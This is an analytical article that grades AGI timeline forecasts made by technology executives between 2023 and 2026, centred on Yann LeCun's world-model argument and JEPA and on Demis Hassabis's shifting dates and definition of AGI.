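# Technology executives who expected AGI later, and how their forecasts fared, 2023–2026

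## The short forecasts and the executives who disagreed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the heads of several AI companies predicted when it would arrive, in some cases very soon. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, gave the earliest date, saying in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Other technology executives answered that AGI would take longer, or that the term was not worth using.

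Musk's date for AGI passed, and he replaced it with a later one. Some of the executives who expected AGI later may have been better forecasters, but it is too early to judge that from their dates. A 2023 forecast that AGI was decades away could have proved wrong by now only if AGI had arrived very early, and most of the short forecasts have not reached their dates either. A better test is whether the doubters made correct predictions that could have turned out false.

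### What AGI means, and why nobody can test for it

One well-known definition comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Caporal quotes it in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* and adds that no definition has wide agreement. The executives who gave dates mostly used their own definitions, which differ widely. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, meant software that does about as well as a normal person on a range of tests. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at one point meant a model that seems like an educated person for an hour of conversation. Musk meant something smarter than the smartest human, so a system that easily met Huang's definition could still fall far short of Musk's.

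Loose use of the term "AGI" has made these forecasts harder to grade. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how the term began in technical papers and how its meaning has since drifted. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The fairest way to grade a forecast is therefore by the criterion its speaker set at the time, if he set one.

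### The forecasts and what became of them

The table lists the main short forecasts and their status in December 2026. "Open" means the latest date the speaker gave had not yet arrived.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Falls due | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, November 2023 | AI that scores about as well as a normal human on many tests, within five years | November 2028 | Open; Huang says AGI is already here |
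| Amodei, August 2023 | A model that seems like a well-educated human for an hour or so, in two or three years | August 2025 to August 2026 | Probably right, on a low bar |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, probably around the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | Failed |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence in 2025, or else in 2026 "for sure" | End of 2026 | About to fail; Musk has moved the date |
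| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, quite likely in two to three years | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | June to September 2025 | Failed on the date; late |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, in two to four years | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
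| Altman, 2025 | AGI probably during the current US president's term | January 2029 | Open |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human perhaps by the end of 2026, no later than 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Musk, September 2026 | AI ahead of people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | 2028 | Open |

Among the short forecasts, Musk's is the clear failure. In an interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024). He also gave a slightly looser timeline in the same interview, saying that AGI, if it means something smarter than the smartest human, was "probably next year, within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024). The outer limit was therefore the spring of 2026.

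Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, says flatly that Musk's forecast for 2025 did not come true. He is not a neutral judge, since he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on the other side. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of old forecasts, calls it "mostly false" and adds that grading is hard because current models are superb at some tasks and poor at others. But Musk's own later statements are enough to show that the forecast failed. In August 2026 he said that AI would reach a superhuman level by the end of 2027, so he does not think it did so in 2025.

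Musk has repeatedly moved his date back. In 2025 he defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything" and promised it by 2026 at the latest. NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called the end of 2026 possible and 2027 the limit. On 31 August he posted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) treats this as the 2024 forecast with a new date, which is a little unfair because the new version left out physical work. Three weeks later, though, Musk dropped that restriction. According to *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), he told the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest. Musk's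 main date moved back 24 months in the roughly 29 months between April 2024 and August 2026, so it was only about five months closer than when he started.

Amodei's forecasts are harder to grade because he has said more and hedged more of it. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 when AI would be roughly human level, he replied that it depended on the threshold. He said a model that came across as "a generally well educated human" over an hour's conversation could be two or three years off, and that a deliberate slowdown for safety was the main thing that could prevent it. But he added that such a model might still be unable to do other things, including taking over most AI research and seriously changing the economy. Those limits are lost when people shorten the forecast to "AGI in two or three years," as they do more often with this one than with his others. He didn't say who would judge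 the conversation or what would count as passing, so the forecast can only be graded loosely. If conversation is the whole test, the chatbots of 2026 seem to pass it on most subjects, though Marcus would object that they still make things up in a way that educated people usually don't. When Amodei returned to the podcast about three years later, he said the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two," which is a wide margin for a forecast of two or three years.

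His claim about code was much more specific, and it proved wrong. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. He expected programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. Taylor took September 2025 as the deadline and marked the claim false "in the relevant sense," arguing that a count of lines is not a useful measure of who does the programming.

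*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and covers one firm, though one with every reason to use AI for programming. Fourteen months after Amodei spoke, the share there was apparently still short of the 90% he had expected within six. He was wrong about the speed of the change, but right about its direction and nearly right about its size. Someone who predicted in March 2025 that AI would write only a fifth of Anthropic's code a year or so later would have been much further off.

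Amodei's bigger forecasts remain open, and their dates differ slightly. His January 2025 forecast of AI that beats almost all humans at almost all tasks runs to January 2028. At the March event he gave two, three or "maybe four" years, and so until March 2029 at the latest, for models that match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and can do any remote work a human can. He put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". Anthropic wrote in 2025, in a passage that Taylor also collects, that it expected systems of about this kind in late 2026 or early 2027. If they haven't arrived by the spring of 2027, Anthropic's forecast will have missed, but Amodei's March forecast will have up to two years left.

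Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the fewest forecasts that can be checked. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes his February 2025 blog post, which said that systems that "start to point to AGI" were "coming into view," a claim no event could disprove. He gave his only usable date that same year, when he said AGI would probably come during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In September 2026 he said that a year earlier he had not expected a short path to superintelligence, but now thought it might happen. On 1 December he told an Amazon conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports much more of that speech, but no date for AGI.

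Huang's five-year forecast has the longest window of the group and one of the least demanding definitions of AGI. He made it at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 29 November 2023 (NBC New York, 2023). According to Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats*, the forecast depended on defining AGI as software that takes tests of basic intelligence and gets results "fairly competitive to a normal human." Five years is longer than the roughly three that would strictly make him a short-timeline leader, but he is in the table because people quote him alongside Musk and Amodei, and because his forecast could come true early. It could prove right by his definition while most people still think AGI has not arrived.

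The failures in this table don't give the error rate of everyone who expected fast progress. Taylor finds that the graded forecasts about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who already expect a lot. Companies also have a financial incentive to predict fast progress. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had made big investments which "have to pay off." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University offered a more charitable account in the same article, saying that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies scaling them up. An executive whose firm is behind in the AI race, or whose customers want ordinary business software, also has something to gain from saying that AGI is far away or irrelevant.

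### The executives who said later, or said no

For convenience, this section calls the five people below "skeptics" because each gave a longer timeline than the leaders above or rejected the term AGI. The label doesn't imply that they were right or wrong.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. He also continued to lead the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Andrew Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera. He was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and then founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, co-founded the French company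 Mistral AI in 2023 and became its chief executive. Satya Nadella became chief executive of Microsoft in 2014 and made the company OpenAI's largest early backer.

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told Google's staff that Hassabis had chosen to hand over daily operations and concentrate on the larger questions around AGI. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes the move as part of a restructuring that followed delayed models and a series of senior departures. Both accounts agree that he no longer runs the laboratory day to day, so only the statements he made before August 2026 date from when he was in charge of Google's main AI models.

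### Dates, "not before" claims and dismissals

These five, and the people they disagreed with, made different kinds of statements. Huang's "within the next five years" gives a date by which something should have happened. LeCun's reply to Musk in April 2024 is a "not before" claim. TNW's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024) reports that he told an audience in London that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence, but "certainly not next year." According to the same article, he also dismisses the concept without giving any time, arguing that there is "no such thing as AGI" because human intelligence is itself nowhere near general. One person can hold all of these positions at once, so it makes more sense to grade statements than people.

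Each statement then gets a mark of right, wrong or unfalsified, the last meaning that nothing has contradicted it so far. LeCun's "certainly not next year" was right. Even Huang and Brockman, who think AGI has arrived, made that claim in 2026, after the year he was talking about. Musk's date of 2025 was wrong. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI able to learn as well as a human was five to twenty years away, or between 2030 and 2045. His forecast is unfalsified, but little could have contradicted it yet because that period has not begun.

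Forecasting an early date for AGI is riskier than forecasting a late one, because in any given year the usual outcome is that nothing happens. A late forecast can fail before its date only if AGI arrives early. A claim that AGI won't arrive before a certain date can be properly tested on that date, but a dismissal can't be tested unless the speaker also says what AI will be unable to do.

A correct "not before" forecast may not have been more accurate than many others. LeCun was right about 2025, but Musk was the only leader in the table who had forecast that AI would surpass humans that year.

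## Yann LeCun: human-level AI needs a different kind of system

LeCun's reply to Musk was an easy forecast to get right, and it left open when he does expect human-level AI. His timeline is shorter than his reputation suggests. In a November 2024 podcast interview, he called human-level AI quite possible within a decade, though not within two years, and said his estimate was not very different from Altman's or Hassabis's. He disagrees with the industry mainly about method. Today's chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and LeCun thinks no amount of further work on them will produce a machine as capable as a person.

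### The dates he gave

| Date | Statement | Where the wording comes from | Falls due | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years" | His own LinkedIn post | December 2028 | Open |
| October 2024 | Human-level AI "years to decades" away | Press quotation from a talk at the Hudson Forum | No date | Too loose to grade |
| October 2024 | With luck, human-level intelligence "within the decade" | Magazine interview in Chennai | Probably 2034 | Open |
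| November 2024 | Quite possible within a decade, but not within two years | Podcast interview | November 2026 for the two-year claim | Right by his own standard |
| February 2026 | AGI still years away | A newspaper's paraphrase of a speech in Delhi | No date | Too loose to grade |
| June 2026 | No "country of geniuses in a data center next year" | Interview on stage at the VivaTech conference | End of 2027 | Open |

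CNBC's *Meta’s AI chief doesn’t think AI super intelligence is coming anytime soon* opened by reporting that LeCun thought current systems were decades away from "some semblance of sentience" and from common sense. LeCun then corrected this on LinkedIn, explaining that by "not any time soon" he meant "clearly not in the next 5 years," according to DailyAI's *Meta’s AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023). Coinspeaker's *Meta’s AI Chief Skeptical about AGI, Quantum Computing* (2023) covered the same event under the subheading "AGI Systems Not Possible for Decades." That subheading attributed to LeCun a much stronger view than his own statement, which ruled out AGI only for the next five years.

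LeCun's reputation for expecting human-level AI to take decades has some basis. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, reported that he thought researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence, and his October 2024 estimate of "years to decades" still allowed for that. But by then he had mostly stopped describing it as decades away. When o3 was OpenAI's newest model, he told a panel at Johns Hopkins University that AGI was several years away, not decades, according to a paraphrase in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*. He was hopeful about five to ten years, given new designs, according to Digital Watch's session summary, *Steering the future of AI*. Press accounts that still say he expects "decades" are usually out of date or give only the far end of a range.

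LeCun gave his fullest forecast in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), with so many conditions that it could hardly fail. He said that if present theories work and no big obstacle turns up, researchers will know in six or seven years whether they are on a good path to animal-level intelligence, and then, "if we are lucky," human-level intelligence could come within the decade. Six or seven years from the October 2024 interview is 2030 or 2031, so he can't have meant by the end of the 2020s. He most likely meant within ten years of the interview, which fits what he told the podcast a month later. But he may have meant within ten years after the first six or seven, which would put the date around 2040.

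Three of his claims have firm dates. The two-year claim of November 2024 has already reached its deadline, and LeCun clearly believes it held. On 22 November 2026 he answered Musk, who had declared that superintelligence was here after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that there was still no robot close to an eight-year-old and no level-5 self-driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Anyone who accepts Huang's announcement of September 2026 would mark the two-year claim wrong, and if it was right, it was a low-risk forecast, nearly as safe as his reply to Musk.

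LeCun's five-year claim is nearly the opposite of Huang's forecast. They spoke within days of each other, and both claims cover the period to the end of 2028. Both could still prove right, because LeCun requires common sense and an understanding of the physical world in addition to the test results that Huang requires.

LeCun made his riskiest claim in June 2026, when he told VivaTech that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2027. The phrase is Amodei's, for the systems that Anthropic expected by early 2027. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei also told a Davos audience in January 2026 that models would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. The Observer places LeCun's remark in a passage about AMI Labs, the company he founded after leaving Meta, so he may also have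 been lowering expectations of his own work. But his wording covers everyone's work, and by early 2028 it should be fairly clear whether he or Amodei was wrong.

LeCun has also forecast the order in which AI will reach animal and human levels, which is a bolder claim than most of his dates. In February 2023 he wrote that AI would have to reach the level of a cat and a dog before it reached the level of a human, in a post that Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces. If machines come to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do while robots still can't match a cat, he had the order wrong, at least on the usual definition of AGI, which covers only intellectual tasks. He would presumably answer that such machines were not human-level. That would protect the forecast by making physical skill part of the definition, so he should get less credit for it.

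### What a child sees in four years

LeCun's best-known argument against relying on text is a piece of arithmetic. A recent version appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese report of 30 November 2026. A big language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, the word-sized pieces into which developers cut text. That is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, and a person would need several thousand years to read it. At three bytes per token, the upper figure comes to

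30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes, or about 100 terabytes.

A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A small child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text. In his Delhi speech, LeCun added that people upload that much video to YouTube in about 30 minutes, according to the Hindustan Times article *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

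The child and the model learn very different things from the same 100 terabytes of data. By four, the child knows that a pushed cup falls and that a toy behind the sofa still exists, and can carry a drink across a room. The model can pass a bar exam, but nobody has managed to build a capable household robot with it. LeCun told the Johns Hopkins panel that the obstacle to such robots was intelligence, not machinery, The Decoder reports. He thinks the results differ both because text lacks something that the world supplies and because the models learn badly from the data they get. He also thinks the AI companies are running out of fresh text, whereas video is close to unlimited.

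LeCun's numbers are rough, and he has changed them. In 2024 he estimated that a typical four-year-old had seen 50 times more data than the biggest LLMs, but by the time of the Johns Hopkins panel he put the two about equal. Training sets hardly grew fiftyfold in so short a time, so he must have lowered his estimate of what the child takes in. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still making the comparison at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026. The latest figures put the toddler ahead by 30 to 90 percent, which is a small margin given that his estimates have already changed by a factor of 50.

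A more serious objection is that bytes don't measure useful information. A child who stares at a blank wall for one minute learns almost nothing, but by LeCun's figures takes in 120 megabytes, as much as 40 million tokens of text. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while people have already removed most of the repetition from text. LeCun partly concedes this when he says that LLMs hold a vast amount of "human-digested knowledge." He could answer that the repetition is useful. A learner discovers that objects persist by watching thousands of them disappear behind things and reappear, and nobody writes that down because everyone already knows it.

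People born blind are a harder case for him. They never receive those 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they grow up with ordinary common sense, so the volume of visual data can't be what matters most. They do handle objects, move about and notice the results. That fits LeCun's broader view that intelligence grows out of acting in a world one can predict, but it also means the byte count explains little.

One user who replied to him on X in November made a different complaint, that the 17-year-old learner driver already "had 17 years of training". This is partly fair, but LeCun had also pointed out in his post that Musk's company has billions of hours of driving data, far more than a teenager's total hours of experience.

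I think the argument supports only the claim that text is a limited source for learning how physical things behave. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether a system trained mostly on text can do most intellectual work.

### From words to pixels

Developers now train the leading models on images and video as well as text. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. LeCun's argument would be out of date if he objected only to training on text.

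On the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025), LeCun described the industry's plan as more synthetic data, thousands of people hired to teach the models and new tweaks to reinforcement learning, and said it was "just never going to work." He also objects to how most models learn from video. LeCun (2024) wrote on a slide for a Harvard lecture: "Generative prediction only works for text and other discrete modalities."

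"Discrete" here means the possibilities come from a fixed list. A language model may have a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, and at each step it gives each token a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. If "mat" and "sofa" are both plausible next words, it can give each a substantial probability. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next.

Video has no such list. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images has more than 470,000 digits, so a model can't give each one a probability. The simplest alternative is to have the model predict a single frame and penalise it by the squared difference from the real one. The prediction with the lowest expected penalty is the average of all the possible futures. If a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll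 left or right, the model does best by drawing a faint ball on each side, which matches neither outcome.

LeCun told his Delhi audience that generative methods "fail for continuous, noisy data." That is too strong as a claim about making video, because modern generators start from random noise and refine it into one particular future instead of averaging many, which produces sharp clips. His narrower point is harder to dismiss. A model that must get every pixel right uses much of its capacity on details such as the flicker of leaves or the texture of a carpet, which it can't predict and which hardly matter for deciding what to do next. Whether such a model also learns physics well enough to act on is an open question, and the quality of its clips is weak evidence either way.

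### How a world model would plan

LeCun instead proposes a world model, which he described to Shaastra as a system trained to predict the state of the world that would result from an action. He prefers to build one using the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he introduced in 2022.

A JEPA has two main parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns visual input into a list of numbers, called a representation, which can include the position of a cup but omit the pattern on the tablecloth. The predictor uses the representation of the current scene to predict the representation of the next one. Training compares that prediction with the encoder's representation of the actual next scene, so the system never has to generate pixels. Unpredictable details make the prediction worse, so training pushes the encoder to leave them out.

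A JEPA can make perfect predictions without learning anything if its encoder gives every scene the same representation. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, a JEPA needs extra training rules that make the encoder represent different scenes differently.

To plan, the system also has to know which action it is considering. Suppose a robot must put a cup on a shelf. It encodes the present scene, imagines a sequence of movements and uses the predictor to work out the state after each one. It then scores the final state by how far the cup is from the shelf, tries other sequences and carries out the best. In symbols, if *s* is a state and *a* an action, the world model *P* gives

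*s*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

and the planner looks for the actions that make the cost of the final state as low as possible. A chess program does something similar when it searches through possible moves, except that its programmers gave it the rules, while a world model has to learn them.

LeCun said at Davos that he could not imagine agentic systems, meaning AI that acts on its own over many steps, without the ability to predict the consequences of their actions. In Delhi he added that LLMs cannot do this. Yet LLM agents were already doing long programming jobs at the time, so either they predict consequences to some degree or agents can manage without doing so. LeCun's best defence is that mistakes in software are unusually easy to correct. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, whereas a robot that breaks a cup can't undo the damage. He accepts that LLMs are strong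 in code, mathematics and law, where language supports the reasoning.

World models can become less accurate over long plans because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors can build up. LeCun makes a similar complaint about LLMs. Planning over abstract states may reduce the problem by needing fewer steps, but testing this requires building a working system.

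### The billion-dollar bet on AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to build such a system, and he now has a large financial interest in being right. His company, AMI Labs, is named after Advanced Machine Intelligence, the term he prefers to AGI. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion, the largest seed round in European history according to the Observer. Financial Express reported a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment (*AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive.

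Nvidia is among the investors in LeCun's company, although in 2023 he explained Huang's optimism by what Nvidia stood to gain. "There is an AI war, and he's supplying the weapons," LeCun said, in remarks carried by OODA Loop. The same suspicion now applies to LeCun, whose company is worth more if LLMs stall. But money can't explain where his view came from. He published JEPA four years before the funding round, and he says his doubts about LLMs made him unpopular at Meta, as Kahn reports. His stake matters more for the future, because changing his mind would cost him money.

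LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted in March that AMI did not yet have a product or a research result in its own name. The closest it had was VL-JEPA, a model for understanding images and language that LeCun and several future AMI engineers had published the previous December. With 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), VL-JEPA reportedly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models on visual tasks while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, the steps that turn its internal representations into text. LeMagIT considered the match unremarkable and the saving more notable. The result supports the claim that predicting representations is efficient, but it doesn't show that such a model can plan.

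Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes further preprints from LeCun's circle, released in late May, as proving the JEPA training target and showing that current models remain brittle. A proof about a training target can establish that, under stated assumptions, the method learns what its designers intended, but not that it will scale up to human-level intelligence.

In September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but by December 2026 it does not appear to have released a product or publicly demonstrated a robot that plans with its models. This is consistent with what LeBrun had said from the outset,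 that AMI would begin with fundamental research and would not ship anything in three months. LeCun's case against LLMs has been tested publicly for three years, but testing of his alternative has barely begun. In November he said that no robot, which includes any built on a JEPA, could yet do what a cat does.

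## Demis Hassabis: from five to ten years to two to three

Demis Hassabis shares some of LeCun's doubts about today's AI, but his predicted dates for AGI have moved much further. In January 2026 he said at Davos that AGI was five to ten years away. In October he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected it in two to three years. He had given almost the same dates in January 2025, then gave later ones for much of the next year.

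### His forecasts in calendar years

In the table, each forecast is counted from the month Hassabis gave it, because "three years away" means a different date depending on when someone says it.

| When he spoke | What he said | Occasion | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | Wall Street Journal conference | By 2033 |
| January 2025 | "Probably three to five years away" | Interview in London | 2028–2030 |
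| March 2025 | Five to ten years | Talk at DeepMind's London office | 2030–2035 |
| 2025 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | An interviewer's later summary, which he accepted | Even odds by 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Interview with Axios | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | "Five to 10 years" | Live podcast at Davos | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 2031–2034 |
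| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | 20VC podcast | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | Interview with Axios | 2029–2030 |
| Late spring 2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | Talk at Stanford | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Wall Street Journal Magazine profile | 2028–2029 |

All of these forecasts were still unresolved in December 2026. The 2023 forecast, reported in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (Bove, 2023), is the loosest and can't be proven wrong before 2033.

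Hassabis's latest forecast for AGI, from October 2026, falls entirely within the range he gave in January 2025. When Kantrowitz (2025) asked him in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* whether AGI was a couple of years off, he said it was probably three to five, which means January 2028 to January 2030. The latest forecast, which appears in Mint's reprint of the magazine profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, means October 2028 to October 2029. The midpoints of the two ranges are three months apart.

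In between, he mostly gave much later dates. Two months after the London interview, he predicted AGI in five to ten years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. That moved the midpoint of his forecast from January 2029 to autumn 2032. He gave Axios the same range that December, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and repeated it to Kantrowitz at Davos in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. The midpoint of the Davos range was mid-2033. By October 2026, nine months later, the midpoint of his forecast had moved more than four years earlier.

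Press reports of the October forecast made the change look smaller by comparing it with the "three to five years" that Hassabis had given earlier in 2026, which 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces to his Stanford talk. That was his view in late spring, but in January he had said five to ten years. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that outlets cite different earlier figures and calls the trajectory disputed. The outlets mostly don't conflict, because Hassabis gave different figures in different months.

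Reports disagree about the forecast Hassabis gave in New Delhi in February. B1 TV's *Inteligența Artificială pe cale să se substituie gândirii umane* (2026) quotes him, through the news agency EFE, as saying five to eight years, although the same article opens with "at most five". The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) gives five or ten years without quoting him. Five to eight years is the safer figure because it comes from a direct quotation.

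Hassabis describes his own forecast as much steadier. On the 20VC podcast in April 2026, he said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, this assessment had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years. "I think we're pretty much on track," Hassabis said.

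Legg's forecast and several of the statements in the table point to 2030, but the Davos and New Delhi windows start in early 2031, and the October window ends before 2030. It would be unreasonable to expect a 20-year forecast to get the exact year right. If three or four years either way still counts as on track, Hassabis's claim is fair, but then almost any date in the table would support it.

### What he means by AGI

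Hassabis's definition of AGI has changed far less than his dates. At Davos he told Kantrowitz that AGI must have every mental ability that people have, "and I mean all," including the rarest. The system would have to propose a breakthrough conjecture in mathematics as well as prove existing ones, find a new theory of physics, and create a new genre of art as Picasso did. He then added physical intelligence, meaning the control that elite athletes have over their bodies.

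Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, since individual humans have done all these things with ordinary brains. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. He also rejected Altman's suggestion that AI had already "whooshed by" AGI.

Hassabis's standard for AGI is one system that could match Einstein, Picasso and an Olympic gymnast, a range no single person has had. "Two to three years" is therefore a much bolder forecast from him than it would be from Huang, who required only test scores like a normal person's.

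He also lists continual learning among the abilities AI still lacks. Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, so the model doesn't change when a chatbot looks up a fact on the web and uses it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from scratch by playing against itself, but Hassabis said at Davos that nobody yet knew whether such methods would work in the messier real world.

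Another is memory. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Hassabis thinks it is wasteful to fill an ever larger window with everything, whereas the brain keeps only what matters.

He also wants AI systems to plan further ahead. People spend four years on a degree to prepare for a job they will have in ten years, while AI systems plan over much shorter periods. Last on the list is consistency. He calls current systems "jagged intelligences" because they can answer a hard question brilliantly and then fail at something elementary when the wording changes.

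Hassabis suspects filling these gaps will take one or two more big breakthroughs, though he allows that scaling up existing methods might be enough. Either way, he is sure large foundation models, the broad class that includes LLMs, will be a key component of AGI. He named LeCun as someone who considers them a dead end, and disagreed with him. Both want world models, but they differ about video. Hassabis sees Google's video generator Veo as a step towards a world model, because he thinks a system that can produce a realistic scene has learned something about how liquids and objects behave. LeCun thinks predicting pixels is a poor way to learn this.

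Hassabis's list of capabilities that AI still lacked hardly shrank while he was bringing his forecast forward. In January 2025 it contained reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent hypotheses. In April 2026, according to Tom's Guide, he told the start-up investor Y Combinator that continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency still needed work. Such a list doesn't imply a date, since a breakthrough might take a month or 20 years. He must have changed his forecast because he came to expect researchers to solve these problems sooner, not because they had already solved them.

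### The Einstein test

Hassabis has long used invention as his benchmark. In January 2025 he wondered whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, but he named no cutoff year. In New Delhi he suggested training an AI on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Reports differ on the test's cut-off year. B1 TV and The News International both quote Hassabis giving 1911, though the second misprints the date of Einstein's theory as 1950. Exame (2026), summarising the October magazine profile, describes an AI with the knowledge of 1901 trying to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905. These appear to be two versions of the test, so both years may be correct. The 1911 cut-off goes with general relativity, and the 1901 cut-off with Einstein's earlier work, including special relativity.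 The name fits the 1911 version better, because two outlets quote him directly and he offered it as a criterion for AGI.

It isn't obvious which version is harder. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so an AI with that cut-off could read the beginnings of general relativity in his papers. It would still have to connect gravity with curved space-time and find the equations. An AI with a 1901 cut-off would get no such help from Einstein, but special relativity was closer to what other physicists, notably Lorentz and Poincaré, were then working out.

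A failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train a large model, so the AI might fail for lack of data rather than inventiveness. A success would be stronger evidence, provided that no later writing had got into the training set. Hassabis said in New Delhi that a system that passed would be AGI, but passing wouldn't be enough to meet his own definition, because rediscovering general relativity doesn't require inventing a new genre of art or having a gymnast's balance.

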